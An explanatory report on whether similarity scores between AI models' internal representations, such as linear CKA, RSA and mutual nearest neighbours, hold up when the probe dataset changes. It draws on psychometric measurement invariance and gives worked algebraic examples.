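# Are Similarity Claims Between AI Models Invariant to the Probe Dataset?

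## How two models are compared, and what the probe dataset does

A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each artificial neuron in the layer. This list is the model's *representation* of the input at that layer. Two models can give the same answers and still have quite different representations, so researchers who want to know whether two models work alike often compare the representations directly. They run both models on the same set of inputs, called the *probe dataset*, and summarize the comparison in one number, called a *similarity score*.

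A similarity score computed on 1,000 Wikipedia passages describes how two models compare on those passages, but researchers usually report it as a fact about the models in general. This matters when someone transfers a finding from one model to another, such as a label for an internal feature or a steering vector (a direction added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour in a particular way). If the models correspond only on the probe dataset, the label or vector can fail on other inputs where someone needs it.

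### From shared inputs to two matrices

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard set-up. Researchers feed the same N inputs to both models and pick a layer in each. If the first model's layer has D neurons, its N representations form the rows of an activation matrix with N rows and D columns. The second model's matrix also has N rows, but it can have a different number of columns.

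In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared 23 language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. One of their probe datasets was a random sample of 1,000 prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each prompt, they took the activations at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) in every layer. A layer 4,096 neurons wide therefore gives a 1,000 × 4,096 matrix, and a layer 2,304 neurons wide gives a 1,000 × 2,304 matrix.

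Row 17 is prompt 17 in both matrices, but column 17 has no shared meaning, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary and the two layers may have different numbers of them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes a deeper problem. If you multiply a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the inverse, the network's output stays exactly the same. The same information is now carried by a different mix of neurons, so a neuron in one model may have no counterpart in the other.

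In a toy example, model A has two neurons and represents a cat as (2, 0), a dog as (2, 1) and a truck as (−4, −1). Model B represents them as (0, 2), (−1, 2) and (1, −4), which are A's points rotated by 90 degrees. The rotation preserves distances, so in both models the cat and the dog are 1 unit apart and the truck is about 6 units from either. Comparing only the first neuron of each model would make them look opposed, because the truck has the lowest value in A and the highest in B.

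Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier, when they wanted to compare brain recordings with the units of a computational model. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, note that a direct comparison needs a map from the parts of one system to the parts of the other, which is difficult to find and generally requires a separate experimental dataset. They instead compare inputs with each other within each system, then compare the two sets of results. All three scores below can be computed this way.

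### Three similarity scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, introduced for brain data, is the most literal version of the idea. For each model, compute the distance $d(i,j)$ between the representations of every pair of inputs. With 1,000 inputs that makes a table of 499,500 distances. Then correlate the two tables:

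$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}_{\,i<j}\big(d_X(i,j),\,d_Y(i,j)\big)$$

RSA measures whether pairs of inputs that are farther apart in one model also tend to be farther apart in the other, across the whole probe dataset. Researchers can choose both the distance measure and the type of correlation. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the distances, is a common choice.

Linear CKA, short for centered kernel alignment with a linear kernel, is the score that Kornblith and colleagues proposed. Write $X$ and $Y$ for the two activation matrices, after subtracting from each column its mean over the probe dataset. Then

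$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up, in effect, the squared covariance of every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, and the denominator brings the result into the range from 0 to 1. The same quantity also equals a comparison of two input-by-input tables, with dot products in place of distances, which is why it needs no pairing of neurons.

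Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite the formula in a way that shows what dominates it. Break each model's activations into principal directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Let $\lambda_i$ be proportional to the variance along direction $i$, and let $u_i$ be the pattern of values that the inputs take along it, scaled to length one. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\langle u_i^X,u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

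Linear CKA weights each match between a direction in one model and a direction in the other by the product of their variances. If a direction has a tenth of the variance of the leading one in both models, agreement along it counts a hundredth as much. Linear CKA therefore mainly measures agreement along the few directions in which activations vary most on the probe dataset. Two image classifiers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 shared about 10 of the 64 dimensions in their second-to-last layers.

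The score became popular because it did well in a test of matching layers between networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of one network from different random starting points and checked whether each layer was most similar to the same layer in another copy, as it should be. Linear CKA picked the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for the methods based on canonical correlation that were then in use.

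Mutual kNN drops the large-scale picture altogether. For each input $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other inputs, once in each model. Call the two sets $S_X(i)$ and $S_Y(i)$. The score is their average overlap:

$$\mathrm{mkNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|S_X(i)\cap S_Y(i)|}{k}$$

The mutual nearest-neighbour score measures how much two models agree on each input's nearest neighbours. It does not measure how they arrange inputs further away. A score of 1 means identical neighbours everywhere, and 0 means no overlap (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026, *Back into Plato's Cave*). With $k=10$ neighbours and 1,024 inputs, a common setting, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance.

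In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) chose mutual kNN after linear CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That seems reasonable, but it also means that two groups can compare the same models on the same probe dataset and disagree about how alike they are because they used different metrics.

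### Dictionary features

A similarity score gives one number for a whole layer, but people often want to know whether two models both have a specific feature, such as one for nationality. Single neurons are a poor place to look for features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons.

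A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It takes a representation $x$ and rewrites it in two steps:

$$h=\sigma(Wx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=W'h$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $h$ has far more entries than $x$ (in one case, 32,768 for a layer of 512 neurons). Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping nearly all entries of $h$ at zero, so the representation of each input becomes a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a column of $W'$, and its entry in $h$ gives its strength on that input. The direction and its entry together make up one *dictionary feature*. Many of these features respond to something a person can name.

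Researchers normally train a separate dictionary for each model, and feature 500 in one dictionary does not correspond to feature 500 in another. They therefore have to describe the features again for each dictionary, and *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) notes that one published set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma models alone has millions of features. Matching features between models would save much of that work. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) matches them by running the same text through both models and pairing each feature in the first dictionary with the feature in the second whose activation correlates most closely with it across tokens. It then discards pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and keeps only pairs that share a keyword among their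 top five tokens.

When features are paired by their activations, the probe dataset determines which features are matched, whereas with CKA it determines only how high the score is. According to Ognev and colleagues, such matching pairs only a minority of the features. They instead train one dictionary for four language models at once. The activations of its features correlate across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate dictionaries matched afterwards.

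### Four kinds of claim

People draw quite different conclusions from these comparisons, and new inputs threaten some of them more than others.

The simplest similarity claim is an absolute one, such as "the CKA of these two models is 0.9." On WikiText, Potter and colleagues report values from 0.106, for two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, to 0.92, for Microsoft's phi-4 compared with itself. Phi-4 scores below 1 against itself because the figure averages over all pairs of layers, including early layers paired with late ones. When the researchers instead matched each layer with its best counterpart, using the same models and inputs, phi-4 scored 1 against itself and the Gemma pair rose to 0.288. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, make the general point that a score such as 0.3 indicates weak or strong similarity only in comparison with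 other scores measured in the same way.

A claim about ordering, such as that model A is closer to B than to C, is weaker than a claim about an absolute score. For example, Potter and colleagues find that models from the same family tend to be more alike, and that the Gemma models are further from the rest. The family pattern is only a tendency, since the lowest score they report on WikiText is between two Gemmas. If every score fell by 0.2 on a new probe dataset, the orderings would all still hold, even though every absolute claim would be wrong. But orderings can also change with the dataset. In the same study, scores from WikiText and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, agreed relatively poorly.

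Another kind of similarity claim, the shared-feature claim, is that two models both have a feature for the same thing. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a dictionary of 32,768 features trained on four language models, after a translation step that puts their activations into a common space. Feature 19604 responds to cardinal numbers in the models shown, and feature 19353 to nationality terms. Both also work in OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary. For any given input, the dictionary keeps the 32 strongest features, and two models' sets overlap by 0.591 to 0.614 on the Jaccard index (features in common divided by features in either set), or about 24 of the 32. Both the overlap and the names of the features depend on the text the researchers ran through the models.

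Finally, a trend claim says how similarity changes along with something else. The best-known example is that better models are more alike. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and found that language models that predicted text better had higher mutual kNN with the vision models. This is a main piece of evidence for their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that models are converging on one shared representation of reality. Herbst and colleagues still see the trend in newer language models when the captions are clean and informative, but with the same models it is weaker on image sets with short, noisy captions.

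A trend may also relate similarity to behaviour. Potter and colleagues had pairs of models play a word-guessing game, and more similar pairs guessed correctly more often. Going from a similarity of 0 to 1 raised correct guesses by an estimated 88% with WikiText as the probe dataset, and by 58% to 63% with three others. The effect was positive with all four datasets, and the researchers found no reliable difference in its size.

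### Two meanings of "invariant"

Papers on similarity scores often use the word "invariant", usually to describe transformations of the activations rather than changes to the inputs. Klabunde and colleagues call a score invariant to a group of transformations if applying them to the activations leaves the score unchanged. Linear CKA is invariant to rotation and uniform rescaling. Models A and B in the cat, dog and truck toy case have a CKA of exactly 1. Mutual kNN is also invariant to rotation, as is RSA with Euclidean distance.

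A score can have too much of this invariance. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a score is unchanged by every invertible linear map, and the layer has at least as many neurons as the probe dataset has inputs, the score is the same for all full-rank representations. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 neurons, such a score would be useless. This is why linear CKA is unchanged by rotations but not by arbitrary linear maps.

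In the other sense, a similarity claim is invariant if it still holds when the probe dataset is replaced and both models stay the same. Ciernik and colleagues use the word this way in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025), where they ask whether similarities between vision models are "dataset-dependent or dataset-invariant". They suggest that two models might represent photographs of raccoons very similarly and photographs of sunflowers quite differently. Linear CKA would then give a high score on the raccoons and a low score on the sunflowers, even though it ignores rotations on both sets.

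Algebra can show whether a similarity score is unaffected by rotation, and this is settled for the common scores. This report is about whether a conclusion drawn from a score still holds on new inputs, which is an empirical question. Psychologists have long faced a version of this question when they give the same questionnaire to different groups of people, and they distinguish three levels of invariance: configural, metric and scalar.

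## Configural, metric and scalar invariance in psychometrics

Psychologists often measure something they cannot observe, such as a person's attitude to immigration, by asking several questions, called items. They treat the answers as signs of one hidden quantity, the *latent factor*. Suppose Germans average 4.2 on the questionnaire and Americans 4.0. The Germans may be more favourable to immigration, or the German wording of one item may be easier to agree with. *Measurement invariance* means that the questionnaire relates to the attitude in the same way in both countries, which would rule out the second explanation.

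Invariance is a property of the questionnaire, so two groups can score very differently on an invariant scale, as Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) stress in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*. They also report that only a small share of comparative studies in sociology and political science check for invariance before comparing groups.

### The definition and the factor model

The standard definition appears in Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*. Let $x$ be a person's answers, $w$ their position on the latent factor and $v$ the group they belong to. The answers are measurement invariant if

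$$F(x\mid w,v)=F(x\mid w)$$

for all values of the three, where $F$ is the probability distribution of the answers. Among people with the same attitude, answers have the same distribution in every group. If you already know someone's attitude, learning their country tells you nothing more about how they will answer.

Invariance is always relative to a grouping. Meredith points out that a test can be invariant between men and women but not among the subgroups formed by splitting each sex by age.

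It is hard to check a whole distribution, so researchers usually assume a linear model, the multi-group factor model. For person $i$ in group $g$ answering item $p$,

$$x_{ipg}=\nu_{pg}+\lambda_{pg}\,\eta_{ig}+\varepsilon_{ipg}$$

Here $\eta$ is the person's position on the factor. The loading $\lambda$ is how much the answer changes per unit of the factor, and the intercept $\nu$ is the expected answer when the factor is zero. The error $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that affects the answer and averages zero. If the factor has mean $\alpha_g$ and variance $\psi_g$ in group $g$, the model implies these item means and covariances:

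$$\mu_g=\nu_g+\Lambda_g\alpha_g,\qquad \Sigma_g=\Lambda_g\psi_g\Lambda_g^{\top}+\Theta_g$$

where $\Lambda_g$ stacks the loadings and $\Theta_g$ holds the error variances. Researchers only observe the left-hand sides. A higher item mean could come from a higher factor mean, a higher intercept or a different loading, and the levels of invariance differ in which of these they exclude.

### Three levels

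*Configural invariance* means that the same factors exist in every group and the same items reflect them, though the sizes of the loadings and intercepts can differ. This supports the claim that the questionnaire measures the same construct in both countries, but Leitgöb and colleagues do not think it justifies any numerical comparison between them.

*Metric invariance* adds equal loadings. One more unit of attitude moves each answer by the same amount in both countries, so researchers can compare differences and relations. They can ask, for example, whether attitudes fall faster with age in one country than in the other, assuming that age affects the answers only through the attitude. If older people in one country read an item differently, the comparison can go wrong even with equal loadings.

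*Scalar invariance* adds equal intercepts, and researchers can compare the average attitude in the two countries only once it holds. A stricter level adds equal error variances. Most applied studies skip it because comparing factor means does not require it, but Meredith argued that fairness requires it. If a test is noisier for one group of applicants, equally qualified people from different groups have different chances of being selected.

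### A worked example

Leitgöb and colleagues' illustration includes three items about immigrants: they should be welcome, should receive support on arrival, and should be encouraged to come. People answer from 1 to 7, and in this version higher is more favourable. If the mean attitude is 1 in both countries, and every item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 1, then each item has a mean of 3 + 1 × 1 = 4, and both countries average 4.

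Now suppose the translation in country B uses a milder word for "encouraged", which raises the intercept of the third item to 3.5. The mean of that item becomes 4.5 and the questionnaire average becomes 4.17. Country B looks more favourable by 0.17 points, or by 0.5 on the third item alone, although attitudes in the two countries are identical. A bigger survey would not remove this false difference, only make it more statistically significant.

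Comparisons of change survive this. If the mean attitude rises from 1 to 2 in both countries, both averages rise by exactly 1 point.

A different loading causes a bigger problem than a different intercept. Suppose the intercept is 3 again, but the third item's loading in country B is lowered to 0.5, perhaps because the translation is vague and people's attitudes influence their answers less. The expected answers to the third item are then as follows.

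| Attitude | Country A | Country B, intercept 3.5 | Country B, loading 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.5 | 4 |

The unequal intercept causes an error of 0.5 points for everyone. The error from the unequal loading grows with a person's attitude, from zero for people at 0 to 0.5 points for people at 1 and 1 point for people at 2. The same rise in attitudes from 1 to 2 therefore moves the average by 1 point in country A and by 0.83 points in country B, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that opinion had shifted more in A.

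Tests of invariance can only find items that behave differently from the others, so they cannot detect a bias shared by all the items. Suppose people in country B tend to agree with any survey statement, so that all three intercepts are 0.5 higher there and all three item means are 4.5. A real difference in attitudes of 0.5 with equal intercepts would give the same means, because the factor has no zero point of its own.

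### Equal loadings with unequal correlations

Correlations between items can differ a lot between groups even when the questionnaire works identically in both. Let every loading be 1 and every error variance be 1, and let the factor variance be 1 in country A and 4 in country B, where people disagree more about immigration. The correlation between any two items is then

$$\frac{\psi}{\psi+1}$$

which is 0.5 in A and 0.8 in B. Reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from the factor, also changes. For the average of the three items it is 0.75 in A and 0.92 in B. The loadings, intercepts and errors are all the same, and only the spread of attitudes differs.

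Meredith's equations give the same result in general. If a test is strictly invariant, selecting a subgroup of the population changes only the mean and covariance of the factors, while the loadings and error variances stay the same. This is why Leitgöb and colleagues say that metric invariance permits comparisons of unstandardized associations, such as regression slopes, but do not include correlations. It is also a reason to be careful when comparing neural network representations, because a similarity score behaves much like a correlation.

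### Testing the levels

Researchers test the levels of invariance by fitting a series of nested models to the data from all groups at once. In the configural model, each group has its own loadings and intercepts. The metric model constrains the loadings to be equal across groups, and the scalar model also constrains the intercepts. Adding a constraint cannot improve the fit, so researchers check whether each one makes it much worse.

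Meredith illustrates this with the scores of 86 women and 71 men, aged about 53, on 12 cognitive tests. A model with equal loadings but different intercepts fitted well (chi-square 143.27 on 129 degrees of freedom, p = .184). When Meredith also forced the intercepts to be equal, the fit became unacceptable (chi-square 191.05 on 137 degrees of freedom, p = .002). One of the tests with unequal intercepts was Information, a test of general knowledge. Meredith thought this was almost surely because the men were more highly educated.

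In a large sample, the chi-square test rejects invariance over trivial differences. Cheung and Rensvold (2002) used two-group simulations to look for better measures, and one they recommended was the change in the comparative fit index (CFI). CFI runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better a model fits than a baseline in which the items are unrelated. The usual rule is to accept the stricter model if CFI falls by no more than about .01.

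Chen (2007) ran two further simulation studies in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*. CFI and RMSEA, a measure of misfit that accounts for model complexity, were about equally sensitive to unequal loadings, intercepts and error variances. SRMR, which summarizes the gaps between observed and predicted correlations, was more sensitive to unequal loadings than to the other two. Many researchers now use several limits together. For example, *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* allows changes of .010 in CFI, .015 in RMSEA, and .030 in SRMR at the metric step or .010 at the scalar step. It also notes there is no consensus on which indices or cutoffs are best.

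Metric invariance often holds when scalar invariance fails. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* compared Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples on several scales. The configural models had CFI values between .928 and .993. Constraining the loadings to be equal lowered CFI by at most .007, but also constraining the intercepts lowered it by a further .023 to .061, and every scale failed the test of scalar invariance. The study therefore treats relations between the scales as comparable across the two samples and advises caution about differences in means.

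The .01 rule can also be too forgiving. *Psychometric evaluation of the Australian interprofessional socialisation and valuing scale* tested a questionnaire for health practitioners and students. CFI was .840 for the configural model and .838 for the metric model, and it fell by another .005 for the scalar model, so the scale passed every step. But .840 is well below the .90 or .95 that researchers normally require, so the factor structure did not describe the answers very well to begin with. Chi-square also rose by 48.56 for the 21 constraints added at the scalar step, which is enough to reject equal intercepts at p < .001.

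A stricter cutoff would have reversed the conclusion as well. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data known not to be invariant and found that a CFI change of .002 worked well as a general cutoff. Whether scalar invariance "holds" therefore depends partly on which cutoff is used by convention.

### When only some items differ

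Full scalar invariance is rare in survey data, so researchers have developed ways to compare groups without it. The oldest is *partial invariance*, from Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén in 1989. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, two items with equal loadings and intercepts across groups may be enough to compare factor means, and the remaining items can have separate values in each group. In the immigration example, a researcher would hold the first two items equal across countries and free the intercept of the third in country B. The model would then correctly show that attitudes are equal and that the third item's intercept is off by 0.5.

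Researchers usually decide which items to free by looking at modification indices, which estimate how much the fit would improve if they dropped a given constraint. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies in which partial invariance was not good enough, and a more recent simulation study in which it did as well as newer methods under various conditions.

Freeing items one at a time is slow and somewhat subjective, especially with dozens of countries. Asparouhov and Muthén introduced the *alignment method* in 2014 to automate the process. The method starts from the configural model, where each group's factor mean and variance can take any value without changing the fit, as long as the loadings and intercepts adjust to compensate. It then picks the means and variances that make as many loadings and intercepts as possible nearly equal, leaving the remaining differences concentrated in a few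 items.

Leitgöb and colleagues give a rule of thumb that alignment works when fewer than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, though it has also worked when half of them did. Success depends on whether the true values are also the simplest, most invariant description of the data, because alignment will return a simpler description if one exists.

A Bayesian method instead assumes that every loading and intercept may differ slightly between groups. It gives these differences a prior distribution centred on zero with a small variance, such as .01. The method works well when there are many small differences that cancel out. If one item differs a lot, the method pulls its estimate towards the average of the groups and can bias the other estimates.

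The estimated difference in attitudes depends on these assumptions. In the immigration example, the item means in country B exceed those in country A by 0, 0 and 0.5. A researcher using either alignment or partial invariance would conclude that attitudes do not differ and one item is odd. But a difference in attitudes of 0.5 with two odd items would fit the data equally well. Fitting one common difference to all the items by least squares gives 0.17. It is impossible to tell from the data alone which of the three is right.

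### Is invariance necessary at all?

Many textbooks treat scalar invariance as a precondition for comparing means. Welzel and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Non-invariance: An overstated problem with misconceived causes*, arguing that a failed invariance test is inconclusive and makes no difference to how a scale relates to other variables across cultures. Their follow-up, *Against the mainstream* (2023), cites their results with an index of emancipative values, which kept its explanatory and predictive power despite failing the tests.

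In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. In one of them, Welzel and colleagues treat a value scale as formative, meaning that the items together define the construct, much as a basket of goods defines a price index. The factor model instead assumes that the construct causes the answers. Meuleman and colleagues also object that checking a scale against related variables already assumes that its scores are comparable, and they give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distorted the conclusions.

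The two sides are partly talking about different comparisons. If countries differ by 2 points on a scale, a translation error of 0.17 points will barely change how the scale correlates with national income. But the same error decides the result of a comparison between two countries whose attitudes are nearly equal. So if a scale has predicted well, that is decent evidence that it is useful across many countries, but weak evidence about any two countries' means.

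Some methodologists reject the invariance requirement altogether. They argue that averaging over items that behave differently is no worse than averaging a drug's effect over patients who respond differently, as doctors do. On this view, the 0.17 is a valid measure of how the countries differ on these three items. An item may also behave differently for reasons that are part of the construct, and freeing it then changes what the scale measures. Under partial invariance, a comparison of Poland with Germany may also rest on different items from a comparison of Poland with Austria.

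This seems right when the questionnaire is fixed and nobody wants to draw conclusions beyond it. It is much less convincing when the items are a sample of the questions one could have asked, because a difference that depends on the third item may disappear when another question replaces it.

### Questionnaires given to language models

Researchers have begun to run these checks on language models that answer human questionnaires, and the results vary widely with the questionnaire and the set-up. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. None of the three reproduced the five personality factors found in people, which is a failure at the configural level. Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico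 Development of Psychometric Scales*, had GPT-4o-mini impersonate about 300 British respondents in each of four studies. Configural and metric invariance with human samples held in all four, but scalar invariance held only for the two scales the researchers had developed from the model's answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. On a work engagement scale, the factor loadings of 10 models matched the human ones no better than they might have if the items had been randomly shuffled. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, therefore asks for scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ordered answer categories, before anyone compares the average scores of models and people. Comparing one model with another raises the same problem. Sühr, Dorner and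 colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. They argue that invariance between models cannot be taken for granted either, because extra training on law would raise a model's score without making it more intelligent in general.

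## How the choice of inputs enters a similarity score

A similarity score, like the correlation between two questionnaire items, can change even if only the spread of what is measured changes. A few lines of algebra show why this happens for linear CKA.

### The covariance of the inputs

Let $a$ be the first model's representation of an input from the probe dataset, and $b$ the second model's representation of the same input. The matrix $\mathrm{cov}(a,b)$ contains the covariance of every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, and $\mathrm{cov}(a)$ contains the variances and covariances of the first model's own neurons. Linear CKA is then

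$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert \mathrm{cov}(a,b)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \mathrm{cov}(a)\rVert_F\,\lVert \mathrm{cov}(b)\rVert_F}$$

This is the earlier formula with each matrix product divided by the number of inputs, which cancels.

Now suppose that both models are linear, so that $a=Ax$ and $b=Bx$ for an input $x$ and two fixed matrices $A$ and $B$. Real networks are not linear, but this case shows the dependence exactly. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs, then

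$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert A\Sigma B^{\top}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A\Sigma A^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert B\Sigma B^{\top}\rVert_F}$$

$A$ and $B$ describe the models, and $\Sigma$, which appears in every term, describes the probe dataset. Only the overall scale of $\Sigma$ cancels, so the score stays the same if every input feature varies twice as much. The score generally changes if some features vary more and others less, or if two features start to vary together.

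Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, calculate CKA exactly for linear models in the one case where this problem disappears. Their input features, unlike those of photographs or sentences, are independent with a variance of 1, so $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and the score depends only on the models' weights.

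If $B$ is a rotated and rescaled copy of $A$, linear CKA is 1 on every probe dataset. For linear models the converse also holds, as long as the probe dataset varies in every input direction. A score of exactly 1 on one such dataset therefore guarantees a score of 1 on all others, whereas a score of 0.99 guarantees almost nothing about the scores on other datasets.

### Two unchanged models that score 0.99 and 0.01

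Take inputs with three independent features, $s$, $t$ and $u$. Model A has two neurons, one equal to $s$ and one equal to $t$. Model B also has two, equal to $s$ and $u$. The only covariance between the models comes from $s$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sigma_s^4}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^4+\sigma_t^4}\,\sqrt{\sigma_s^4+\sigma_u^4}}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of $s$ on the probe dataset, and likewise for the others.

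| Variance of s | Variance of t | Variance of u | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Both models stay the same from row to row. On every input, one neuron has an identical activation in both models, and they have nothing else in common. The score varies this much because the formula squares the variances.

If the features are normally distributed, RSA with squared Euclidean distances and Pearson's correlation follows the same formula and so gives the same three values.

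Something like this could easily happen with language models. Let $s$ be the language a text is in, which both models encode, let $t$ be a property that only the first model encodes, and let $u$ be a property that only the second encodes. The models look nearly identical on a probe dataset in twenty languages, because $s$ varies a lot, but they look unrelated on an English-only dataset, where $s$ is constant.

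The choice of dataset can also change which model is more similar to A. A third model, C, encodes $t$ and a fourth independent feature with the same variance as $t$. On the first dataset in the table, A has a CKA of 0.99 with B and 0.07 with C. On the last, it has a CKA of 0.01 with B and 0.70 with C.

A feature's variance inside a model also depends on how strongly the model encodes it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes an RSA comparison of many small networks, each trained to output two features of varying difficulty. Networks trained on the same two features should be the most alike, followed by those with one feature in common. The paper reports that the scores departed substantially from this pattern because the networks represented some features much more strongly than others. So even a perfectly balanced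 probe dataset would not weight the features equally.

### Small directions and single outliers

By 2022, researchers had found two practical consequences of this weighting. The first is that linear CKA can miss a large loss of information. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took the last layer of BERT, a language model with 768 neurons per layer, and deleted its principal directions one by one, starting with those of least variance. They compared each reduced representation with the original, and judged the difference against the CKA difference between copies of BERT trained from different random starting points.

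The CKA difference exceeded this yardstick only after they had deleted 97% of the 768 directions, leaving about 23. By then, a simple classifier that predicts a sentence's sentiment from the representation had fallen from 80% to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap, did somewhat better, exceeding its own yardstick after they had deleted about 85% of the directions, when accuracy was 70%.

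Whether a direction in activation space has low variance depends on the inputs. Activations might hardly vary along a direction across encyclopedia articles but vary a great deal along it across film reviews. If two models differ along that direction, the difference could have almost no effect on linear CKA with the first probe dataset and largely determine the score with the second.

The other consequence is that a few unusual inputs can decide the score. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) take a set of representations, copy it, and move some of the points in the copy a distance $c$ in one direction. If a fraction $\rho$ of the points stays in place, then as $c$ grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy tends to

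$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the remaining points, measured from the centre of the original set, and $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length of all the points. The participation ratio $\gamma$ is roughly the number of directions along which the activations vary. It equals $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$.

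The formula also covers a single outlier, because moving one point away from all the others is equivalent to moving all the others away from it. With 10,000 inputs, a point of typical length and a participation ratio of 25, the score approaches about 0.0005 as the point moves farther away. A reader would take a score this low to mean that the two sets are unrelated, even though they differ on only one input.

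A single point has to move a long way to lower the CKA score. Among $N$ inputs, one at distance $c$ from the rest adds about $c^2/N$ to the variance in its direction, so with 10,000 inputs it has to be 1,000 units away to add 100. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Davari and colleagues had to move a single point thousands of units to bring the score down. Moving a whole class lowered it at much shorter distances. They chose a direction that left the boundaries between classes intact, so one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the moved representations with over 90% accuracy while the CKA between them fell to nearly zero.

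Researchers have also changed CKA scores on purpose. They retrained a network to have high CKA between its first and last layers, or low CKA between all its layers, while keeping its outputs nearly the same. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to about 85.4% in both cases. In one network retrained for high CKA between all layers, the training moved the representations of a group of images from a single class far away from the rest, although the researchers had not specified that method.

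These are deliberate manipulations, and Davari and colleagues accept that some may not arise in many applications. They do not reject linear CKA, but they recommend using several measures together and being careful with models whose training is unknown. They also cite earlier work that traced a pattern of high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant data points. The outlier problem therefore occurs in ordinary networks too, and whether a researcher encounters it depends on which inputs are in the probe dataset.

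### High scores between models that encode different things

In the first example the models at least shared a feature. They need not share any. Suppose model A has one neuron that encodes the shape of an object, and model B has one that encodes its colour. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(\text{shape},\text{colour})^2}{\mathrm{var}(\text{shape})\,\mathrm{var}(\text{colour})}=r^2$$

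where $r$ is the correlation between shape and colour in the probe dataset. If most round objects are red and most long ones are green, so that $r=0.9$, the score is 0.81. If shape and colour are independent, it is 0. The 0.81 is a fact about the objects someone chose to photograph.

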